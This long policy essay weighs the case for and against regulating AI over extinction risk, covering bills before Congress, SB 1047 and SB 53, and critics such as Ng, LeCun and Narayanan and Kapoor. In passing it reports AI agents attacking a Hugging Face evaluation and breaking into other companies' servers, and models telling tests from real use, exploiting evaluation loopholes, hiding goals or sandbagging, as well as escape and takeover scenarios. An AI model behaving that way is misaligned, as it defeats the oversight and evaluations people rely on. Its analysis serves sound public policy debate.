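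The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to dealing with loss of control because it would require tests before a company uses a model internally. It is also the only one of the three to address pacing directly. It would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Maloy, the bill's one Republican sponsor, says that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

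A law like this needs an agency with enough staff to enforce it. The think tank IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI. Timing is a bigger problem, because most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. Even if the new Congress passed the act in January 2027, most of its rules would not start until July 2028. In September 2026, Amodei was worried about a swarm that could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, a period that would end well before then.

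Passing any of the three will be hard. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress. This gives them control of both chambers, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Supporters will therefore need Republican votes and probably Trump's signature.

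Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, has a much narrower test for blocking a model. It requires a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The test doesn't cover automated AI research, the fourth risk on Amodei's June list.

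The word "imminent" matters more than the numbers. Evaluators would see no sign of imminent disaster in a model that hides a bad goal, so this test could let through the kind of model that the extinction argument is about. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it arguably makes blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. A narrow test does protect companies from officials who want to punish them for political reasons, much more than a test like "unacceptably dangerous" would. But the draft's test is too narrow for a danger that evaluators may be unable to foresee, and Amodei's November principles would require considerably more.

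### How far the comparison with aircraft holds

Aviation shows that a government can require approval for a dangerous product without destroying the industry that makes it. The comparison with AI is weaker when it comes to the tests themselves. Regulators expect engineers to show that a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can defend such a figure because they understand how metal fatigues, and cracks behave much the same way from one wing to the next. They can also load a part until it breaks, and they have records from millions of flights.

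Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for loss of control, because there is no record of AI takeovers to learn from and researchers can't yet read a model's goals from its weights. Unlike an aircraft, a model may also behave better when it can tell that someone is testing it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations; the Hugging Face agents attacked the evaluation itself.

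Tests of ability are more useful than tests of intention. If a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, it doesn't matter whether it would. A developer can therefore rely on ability tests as long as the model isn't deliberately underperforming. Once a model can do something catastrophic, the developer needs to know whether it would, and existing tests are much worse at measuring that. So Amodei's proposal looks stronger as protection against misuse than against loss of control, which is the more likely route to extinction.

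Embedded evaluators would help with this, because they could watch how a company trains a model instead of only testing the finished model. Amodei takes the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside employees. That precedent is mixed, since American regulators had examiners inside the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis and still didn't prevent it. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

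Aviation also shows the risk of letting companies pay their own testers. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of these aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Anthropic's draft would allow AI companies to pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. An evaluator could still hope for repeat business, so this condition removes only part of the conflict of interest.

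### Too weak or too early

Mowshowitz thinks the measures are far too weak. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but says Amodei asserts without argument that good management and moderate caution can make the risks of much stronger systems acceptably small. He also criticises Anthropic's "race to the top", its strategy of leading the industry so that rivals copy its safety practices. To lead, Anthropic must itself race towards superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to go faster. He considers even the "top" of this race "woefully inadequate".

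His criticism of the race is mainly an argument against relying on voluntary action. A law that bound every company would reduce the need for Anthropic to stay ahead, and Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that federal rules should be a floor and that liability should remain. It is harder to say whether the rules are strict enough. Amodei would start with the dangers emerging now and tighten the rules as new dangers appear. This works if the dangers grow gradually and legislators respond quickly, but AI could suddenly become much more capable, and the 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act suggests that legislators won't be quick.

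Other experts think the alarm is premature. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes researcher Giansiracusa, who doesn't "really see the cause for concern" and says progress may or may not speed up. He thinks AI writing more code shows that it is helpful but is far from showing that it can improve itself without people. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology accuses the big companies of jumping on a "hype train".

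This objection is strongest against the speed limit, because the case for that measure depends on recursive self-improvement being close. But if new models add little to AI research, companies lose little by waiting 90 days to use them for it. If the models help with research but don't set off runaway self-improvement, companies lose more by waiting and the delay prevents less harm. The case for hacking tests doesn't depend on this forecast, because AI systems have already broken into other companies' servers.

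Bengio's International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but rules that wait for proof may come too late. For extinction, the proof would be the disaster itself, so some action has to come before proof. Amodei's old worry that a law will require the wrong tests still applies. Congress could let an agency update the tests as researchers learn more, as the SAFE AI Act would, but this would give officials more of the discretion that Amodei wants to limit.

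## The case against regulating on grounds of extinction

Dario Amodei and the sponsors of the three bills in Congress disagree about how strict a law should be. Many investors, engineers and officials would rather have no such law. Some think the danger is imaginary, and others think delay would cause more deaths than it prevented. Still others trust the courts and existing agencies to deal with AI, or think people have predicted disaster too often to be believed.

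### Whether anyone can test the claim

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and Coursera, said in September 2026 that warnings of extinction are "much more science fiction than science". *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also thinks the industry stokes fear to win publicity and shape regulation. His view has barely changed since December 2023, when he told a US Senate forum that AI had roughly a one in 10 million chance of causing human extinction over a century.

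If he is right, the risk of extinction is a poor reason to regulate AI. A one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, or about eight a year over a century, far fewer than lightning causes. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk is at least a million times higher and covers only a decade.

Ng also wrote in 2023 that he could not prove AI harmless, just as he could not prove that radio signals from Earth won't attract hostile aliens. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, similarly calls the fears "vague and unfalsifiable". But if nobody can test claims about superintelligence, nobody can test Ng's own figure of "one in 10 million" either, and it is a much more confident claim than "we don't know".

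The complaint is also only partly right, because people can check earlier steps in the argument even though nobody can watch an extinction and then revise the theory. One such step is the claim that capable models will break rules to get results. The intrusions of summer 2026 are some evidence for it, while a decade in which models became far more capable and never deceived their developers would be strong evidence against it. Sharp replies that the Hugging Face attack did very little damage and that safety organisations dramatised it.

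Sharp is more persuasive when he takes the scenarios one at a time. He argues that a bioweapon that killed billions would be very hard to make, that a nuclear launch almost always needs several people, and that most large banks keep offline backups. He accepts that self-improving AI will exist soon "if it doesn't already", but doubts that AI agents will ever have malicious intentions of their own.

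People who believe in the risk answer that a superintelligence would find a way to cause extinction that nobody had listed. No safeguard could refute this claim, so it is fair to call it unfalsifiable, but it could still be true. A beginner at chess should expect to lose to a grandmaster even without knowing how. The comparison assumes that the machine would be working against people, though, so the disagreement depends on whether training can produce goals that nobody chose, which could be dangerous without being malicious.

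Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and used to lead AI research at Meta, has a more technical objection. In 2024 he compared trying to control superhuman AI with trying to make jet airliners safe in 1925, before anyone had built a jet engine. In April 2026 he told an audience that large language models are not the future of AI and that human-like intelligence needs a new approach, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). A month later he called extinction fears wrong and "extremely destructive", and said they had left some high-school students depressed, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026).

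LeCun's argument is about timing, and it has become harder to defend. He told Axios that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning" only two months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. His company, AMI Labs, is also trying to overcome the limits he describes, and his argument offers little reassurance if it succeeds. For that case, he separately proposes building AI that pursues objectives set by people and cannot act against fixed guardrails. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that nobody knows how to write guardrails that a superintelligence couldn't get around.

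### Deaths from delay

The investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of the argument that any slowing of AI will cause deaths. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 calls allowing deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder". In an essay that June, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he had called the idea of AI deciding to kill people a "category error", arguing that AI is code that people own and control. Both texts predate the AI agents of 2026. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has since moderated its position somewhat. In December 2025 it proposed a federal law that would punish harmful uses of AI and require some transparency from developers, though it still opposed rules on how they build models.

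A rough calculation shows when delay would be worth it. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose better AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a rule delays it by one year. The delay would then cause six million deaths. Extinction would kill about eight billion people. So even if future generations count for nothing, the delay prevents more deaths than it causes if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, or about one in 1,300.

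If Ng's estimate is right, no rule could reduce the risk by this much, because the total risk is much smaller than that. If Hubinger's is right, a rule would have to remove only less than a hundredth of the risk. Andreessen's argument therefore works only for people who already think that extinction is very unlikely or that the rule wouldn't reduce the risk.

The argument also works better against a moratorium than against a test that takes a few weeks. Faster AI would shorten only part of the wait for a cure, since a drug that a computer designs in an afternoon still needs years of human trials.

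### Innovation by default

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defended permissionless innovation in a 2014 book of that name. He argues that a government that plans for every worst case will also prevent many of the best cases, because nobody knows in advance which experiments will succeed. He therefore thinks people who want to restrict a technology should have to justify the restriction. For AI, he would rely on product liability, consumer-protection law and the agencies that already oversee drugs, cars and aircraft. In 2024 he proposed a "learning period" without new AI rules, and he defended the idea before a House subcommittee in May 2025. The House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws that month, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

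Thierer allows an exception for harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Extinction is irreversible and catastrophic. The dispute is mainly about whether it is probable, and a law passed once the threat was tangible and immediate would probably come too late.

Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He argues that there is no "one" AI to regulate, only tools with particular uses in medicine, commerce or defence, and that existing law, with modifications, can deal with each. He is also sceptical of letting the industry regulate itself, since most successful examples of self-regulation come from industries that can do the public little harm. Lind is encouraged that Trump and Lina Khan, who enforced antitrust law under Joe Biden, both want to use existing law. But in the post he quotes,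 Khan also says that government "can and must" pursue new efforts alongside existing law, so she only partly supports his case.

Dividing AI by use works well for a self-driving car or a program that reads X-rays, but not for a general-purpose model that is still inside the company that built it, because the model has no particular use yet and no agency is clearly responsible for it. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was at that stage.

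### What liability can and cannot deter

Thierer's approach also depends on the threat of lawsuits to make companies careful. In 1984 the legal economist Steven Shavell set out when liability after harm does this better than rules imposed beforehand. Liability has the advantage when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and when rules are expensive to administer, while rules are better when a company couldn't pay for the harm it caused, or when victims would be unlikely to sue successfully.

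AI companies know far more about their models than any official does, which is a strong argument for liability, but their limited ability to pay is a strong argument against it. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so it would be worth spending up to that amount to remove the risk. But the company can't lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion, and liability gives it no reason to spend more than that.

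Liability can't deter companies from risking extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. Executives' wish to stay alive is a real incentive to be careful. But they stand to gain a fortune if the gamble succeeds, and most of the people who would die otherwise have no say in whether to take it.

In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to hold AI developers liable for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe makes lawsuits impossible. If an AI system caused a small accident that could easily have become a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Developers would also have to carry insurance, although that requirement is itself an *ex ante* rule. The proposal could work well for cyberattacks, where small incidents resemble large ones. It would work less well for a model that behaves safely until it is strong enough to take over, because there might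 be no small accident to sue over.

A regulator may still choose bad rules, which can do harm without making anyone safer. But licensing and liability can coexist. American nuclear plants need a licence and, under a 1957 law, must also carry liability insurance.

### Earlier predictions of disaster

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sees the alarm about AI as another in a long line of scares that came to nothing. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* lists examples such as a 1964 claim that the world had entered an age of famine, warnings in the 1970s that the planet couldn't support four billion people, and a 2019 forecast that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions. He worries that exaggerated fear will produce rules that stifle economies and hurt the poor more than elites.

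Sharp adds an example from AI. In 2019, OpenAI researchers, including Amodei, thought the language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. OpenAI released the full model later that year and had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then. However, OpenAI had mainly feared spam and fake news, so although the episode shows that Amodei can be too cautious, it is weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

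A common reply to this kind of argument is that survivors only ever observe failed predictions of extinction, because nobody would be left to discuss one that came true. They would therefore see a perfect record of survival whether the chance of extinction in the past century had been 1% or 50%.

This reply is sound, but it doesn't address most of the predictions on Lewis's list. Famines and pandemics leave plenty of survivors, so people would know if those predictions had come true. Their failure suggests that forecasters of disaster tend to exaggerate, so it is fair to discount new warnings somewhat.

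Another weakness of the list is that some of its examples don't support Lewis's argument. He counts seven million deaths from Covid-19, roughly the number that governments officially recorded. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in the first two years alone, and *The Economist*'s estimate for the whole pandemic is well above 20 million. By that measure, the 2019 forecast was about right. Scientists who took the danger of famine seriously helped prevent the predicted famines by breeding better wheat and rice. Lewis makes an exception for nuclear war, which he accepts was a genuine existential threat, but the reduction in that threat, which he credits to dismantling weapons, is an example of governments restricting a technology before a disaster happened.

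David Moschella's *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism*, written in June 2023 for ITIF, a pro-innovation think tank, argues that governments should be patient because Covid-19 had shown the danger of making major decisions quickly and under pressure, and rules written in 2023 would be guesses. Moschella expected the risks to build up slowly, as with climate change, and thought that general machine intelligence beyond human level "won't happen for a very long time, if ever". His advice made sense given that forecast. Amodei also thought in 2023 that it was too early for detailed rules, but he now thinks there is less time.

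### SB 1047, the California bill that failed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or comparable harm by a model acting largely on its own.

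OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Andreessen Horowitz, Ng and LeCun. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal and that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California. Ng argued that lawmakers should regulate applications instead of general technology, because the manufacturer of an electric motor can't know whether it will go into a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Others feared the bill would harm open-source AI, because developers can't control what other people do with a published model. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Musk supported the bill.

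That August, Wiener accepted amendments, some of them suggested by Anthropic, that removed a proposed new regulator and largely limited fines to violations that had already caused harm or created an imminent threat. Much of the final bill's force came from *ex post* enforcement, which its opponents say they prefer, but most of them still opposed it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting, and that it might curtail innovation. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Newsom thus accepted part of Ng's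 case about applications, but not the claims that the danger was science fiction or that courts could deal with it afterwards.

A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, after a panel of experts he had appointed recommended an approach based on transparency.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | More than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
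| Before training | Safety protocol, protection against theft, ability to shut the model down | No specific duty |
| Release | Forbidden if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No restriction, but the developer must publish a safety framework and report on the model |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
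| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 lets developers decide whether their models are safe enough, although the state can fine a large company that breaks its own published framework. It also keeps the computing threshold from SB 1047, even though Newsom had criticised that bill for relying on size. His criticism looks stronger now, because Jared Kaplan says most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below that threshold. SB 1047 might therefore have missed many of the models that people now worry about, and SB 53 may miss them too.

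### The Trump administration's position

The federal government has gone further than Newsom in the same direction. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing "onerous" regulations that hold back American AI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). But the plan also asked officials to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

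After the Senate refused to override state AI laws, Trump signed an order in December 2025 against what he called a costly patchwork of state rules. In January, the Attorney General's memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) set up a Justice Department unit to challenge such laws in court. In April the department joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, which has nothing to do with extinction. The law firm Proskauer (2026) thinks this was the government's first attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains that the order itself doesn't cancel any state laws, so they stay in force unless someone overturns them. The privacy group EPIC complained that the order alludes to many of AI's risks but offers no solutions.

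Vice President JD Vance was more equivocal than Trump in September 2026. On 14 September he said it felt "a little bit weird" that AI companies were begging for regulation, and compared their request to a Trojan horse, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). But he also said that the government was concerned and wanted to "regulate smartly". Later that week he told the labs not to build "Frankenstein" and then ask for government regulation, according to a Times of Oman headline (2026). The challenge is reasonable, since a company that thinks its product might kill everyone could stop making it. The companies answer that their rivals would carry on, so they want a law that binds everyone.

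On 19 September Trump promised not to "in any way hinder or stifle" the AI industry's growth, and predicted that AI could one day make up as much as 25% of the American economy, as Ma (2026) reports in *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*. He said the existing criminal and civil justice system could "very easily" deal with bad behaviour. He also announced an "AI Force", though its purpose was unclear, according to ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026). Ten days later the White House presented its voluntary accord with the industry alongside an executive order on "super intelligence". Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

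The administration's conduct in June is hard to reconcile with these arguments. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily let the government examine certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from accessing two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

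Anthropic had released Fable 5 only days earlier. Officials acted after discovering that users could bypass its guardrails, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. An unnamed source said the company had 90 minutes to act and had completed testing with the government before the release, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions some weeks later, but Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 only to American organisations the government had approved, Newsday (2026) reported.

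A defender of the administration could say that this is how permissionless innovation should work. Anthropic released a product, a specific flaw appeared, and officials used their existing powers over exports. The concern was cybersecurity, so the block doesn't mean that anyone in the White House had come to fear extinction. But officials withdrew a model that had reportedly passed their own tests, and Anthropic warned that the same treatment, applied broadly, could "essentially halt" new frontier models. Developers may find it harder to plan when they have to guess what officials will object to than when they have a published standard to meet, and one of the main reasons for opposing regulation is to spare companies that kind of uncertainty.

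## The case for regulating AI on grounds other than extinction

Some researchers doubt the extinction argument but still want governments to regulate AI. They worry more about people and companies using it in ways that lead to mass surveillance, discrimination and the concentration of wealth and power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton developed this view in detail in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

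In *AI as Normal Technology*, "normal" means comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and under human control. Many readers took the word to mean that AI didn't matter much. The follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, concedes that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

### From a better model to a changed world

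Narayanan and Kapoor divide what people usually call AI progress into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use those products, and the use spreads through the economy. Invention can be very fast while the later stages are slow. Electricity had barely raised productivity nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work before they gained much from it. A program can teach itself chess in hours because losing a game does no harm, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because their mistakes can kill people.

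"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI's dangers, like its benefits, come mainly from deployment. Before a company lets a system make important decisions, the system has to prove itself on less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible robs the shop, its owner will switch it off long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. A system might behave well only until it has enough power to stop pretending, but the paper calls such deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one.

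They also doubt that AI will far outperform people, because people can use AI too. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* casts some doubt on this prediction. It reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, after the professionals had a large lead in 2025.

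The argument about slow adoption is much stronger for jobs and growth than for loss of control, because an escaped model wouldn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it before doing harm. The unreleased OpenAI model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face had not been adopted by anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor have accepted a similar point about human attackers, writing in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything.

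### Many defences instead of one gate

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from an accident or attack and recover from it. They contrast this with what they call nonproliferation, which means trying to restrict powerful AI to a few actors through licences, export controls or bans on publishing model weights.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a convincing email to steal a password. A request for a persuasive email can look the same to a model whether it is for marketing or fraud, so training the model to refuse will either block honest users or miss criminals. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. They propose guarding against biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would also help against terrorists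 who never used AI.

Their case against nonproliferation is largely practical. Nuclear controls work as well as they do because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. In the May essay, they argue that AI has no such bottleneck and that rivals can match the best models within months. Keeping control would therefore require ever harsher rules, perhaps including limits on what researchers may publish. If everyone relies on a few approved models, a flaw in one could also affect everything built on it.

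The May essay calls a government measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic meets all three criteria to some degree. Officials acted on a flaw in the guardrails, the burden fell on the company and its customers, and Congress took no part in the decision.

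Some people who reject the view that AI is a normal technology still agree with the policy conclusions drawn from it. The critical essay *AI is not normal technology* argues that those conclusions may be right because AI is so unusual, since slowing AI down would weaken a country's defences while its adversaries improved their attacks.

But resilience only helps a society that survives the first failure. Suppose an attack has to get past five independent defences, and each stops half the attempts that reach it. One attempt in 32 would succeed, so after 30 attempts the chance that at least one has succeeded is about 61%. A country can accept that risk if a successful attack means a week without electricity, but not if it means extinction. The defences also might not be independent, because a capable AI could look for one method that defeats all five.

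Resilience can still reduce the risk of extinction, since an AI trying to release a pathogen might have to order the same DNA that a terrorist would. But resilience helps most against methods that people have already thought of, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to find one that they haven't.

Another difficulty is cost, since hospitals, schools, power companies and small government agencies would have to improve their security, usually with public money. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US federal government is bad at such coordinated work, which is partly why a single order to an AI company looks tempting. Their alternative to a halt therefore depends on the government becoming much more competent, and they don't show that it would do so in time.

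### Policy for people who disagree about the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect experts to agree about extinction, and they don't think policymakers can settle the matter by multiplying probabilities by harms. They regard the published percentages as personal judgements because there are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a probability.

They propose that governments prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. More technical expertise in government, early warning systems and research on AI's risks all meet this standard. They also argue from liberty that a state shouldn't restrict people on the basis of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. This principle counts against a moratorium, but it can't be absolute, because reasonable people also disagree about whether to run the risk, and those who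 object can't opt out of an extinction.

Their own proposals to increase competition, including through open release of models, fail the test. They acknowledge that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, but still recommend pursuing them "cautiously" while preparing to change course. Changing course might not be possible, because nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them.

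They also call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before later measurements ruled that out. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to creating such a category and then giving it low priority. The asteroid example seems to support this objection, because the sensible response to the 2% estimate was to take more measurements urgently and think about how to deflect the asteroid. Astronomers also knew they had seven years, whereas AI researchers don't know how long they have.

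### What changed by November 2026

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation, STABL, and restated the position. They sort opinions by whether people take AI's power seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. They say that many AI company heads and some of the industry's strongest critics see the power but neglect the obstacles. These critics try to keep society safe mainly by slowing the technology. Other people see the obstacles clearly but want to keep institutions as they are. STABL aims to take both the power and the obstacles seriously. For example, if AI designs drugs quickly but clinical trials take years, it would ask how to make the trials faster.

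Narayanan and Kapoor's tone has changed more than their policy. In 2025, they wrote that keeping control of AI did not require drastic policy interventions, but the new text calls for "dramatic institutional change". It also predicts that capabilities will keep improving quickly and includes alignment in a portfolio of defences, although resilience is still central.

The authors also give recursive self-improvement more attention. In the 2025 essay, they said it might be possible but thought a gradual increase in automation more likely. Now they plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended research, for early warning. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents had written. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can check the answer and tasks where it can't. If they are right, self-improvement will be slower than Amodei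 fears, though much AI research consists of code and experiments that computers can check.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also moved somewhat closer to Amodei on buying time. In their May essay, they accepted that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. Amodei would use the time mainly to make the models safer, while Narayanan and Kapoor would use it to protect hospitals and power grids from attack. These plans don't conflict, and a government could pay for both.

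### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Other researchers object to the extinction debate itself because they think it draws attention away from harms that are already happening. Lawfare's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* cites examples such as the miserable working conditions of many data labourers and the use of AI for surveillance.

In July 2023, Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two co-authors argued in the magazine *Noema* for regulating AI on grounds other than extinction. They also thought it implausible that a rogue AI would cause extinction, partly because AI depends on people to make its chips and keep the power on, so killing them would be self-defeating. That is a good reason to doubt a sudden takeover by today's systems. It is a weaker reason to doubt the danger from an AI that could wait until robots did this work,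 and it doesn't apply to a terrorist using AI to design a disease.

Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks computer scientists misjudge the danger because they focus on the machine and neglect the society around it. He argues that social institutions shape how far AI can go. Laws and markets restrain the companies that own the models, but markets also push them to race. Mueller's argument is therefore a better reason to strengthen institutions than to assume they will be enough.

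Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in AI copyright cases, makes a narrower objection in *Big AI to humanity* (2026). He finds it plausible that AI systems could hack their way out of containment, but he thinks science-fiction scenarios do little to reveal "paths to realistic policy change". The bills now before Congress weaken this objection, since fear of such scenarios helped produce specific proposals for testing and audits.

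The best evidence is against the claim that warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people and published the results in *PNAS* in 2025. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms, which remained greater.

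Legislatures have limited time, so debate over extinction could still crowd out other AI bills. TechTarget's *AI existential risk* quotes the AI ethicist Gupta, who complained in 2023 that open letters "consume attention cycles" without leading to real change. But American state legislatures considered about 700 AI bills in 2024, by Narayanan and Kapoor's count, and passed dozens of them. California's governor signed 17 bills on generative AI in the month before he vetoed SB 1047. Legislators might have passed more without the argument over extinction, but there is no obvious sign that it crowded out other bills.

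People who dismiss the large claims about AI can also lose influence over how it is regulated. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the political left has largely refused to engage seriously with the technology and has ceded the debate to the right. If so, some of the people most concerned about workers and inequality have given up that influence.

### How policy scholars divide

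In September 2026 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?*, a collection in which its scholars discuss the danger and the necessary regulation. Work Brookings published around the collection shows disagreement about both what to prioritize and what kind of law to pass.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) advised policymakers to spend most of their effort on more urgent harms while research on misalignment continued. It argued that superintelligence could be extremely dangerous but that there was "plenty of time", because there was no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at a technician's level. That premise now looks weak, because METR attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI. Present harms may still deserve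 more effort, but the case for prioritizing them now has to rest on how serious they are.

Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, argue for legislation because many Americans don't trust AI, a reason that doesn't depend on forecasts of superintelligence. They reject both industry self-regulation and strict approval before release, and want rules that keep people in charge of decisions and give civil society a voice. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, also thinks self-regulation alone is inadequate. His *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* concentrates on making the labs' decisions serve the public interest. Wheeler's argument could support the kind of oversight that Amodei wants, whereas Beier and MacCarthy would stop short of an approval system like the one for aircraft.

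### Measures that both camps want

Narayanan and Kapoor include incident reporting and whistleblower protection among the policies that would help whatever AI turns out to be. Their May essay adds transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as areas of agreement with people who see AI as abnormal. Amodei supports incident reports and outside testing too, and some state laws already require reports. The two camps would nevertheless use these measures to look for different things:

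| Measure | To guard against extinction | To deal with present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Escapes, deception and near misses, including those inside a company | Fraud, discrimination and injuries involving products in use |
| Outside audits | Dangerous abilities and the way a company trains its models | Errors and bias where a bank, hospital or employer uses a model |
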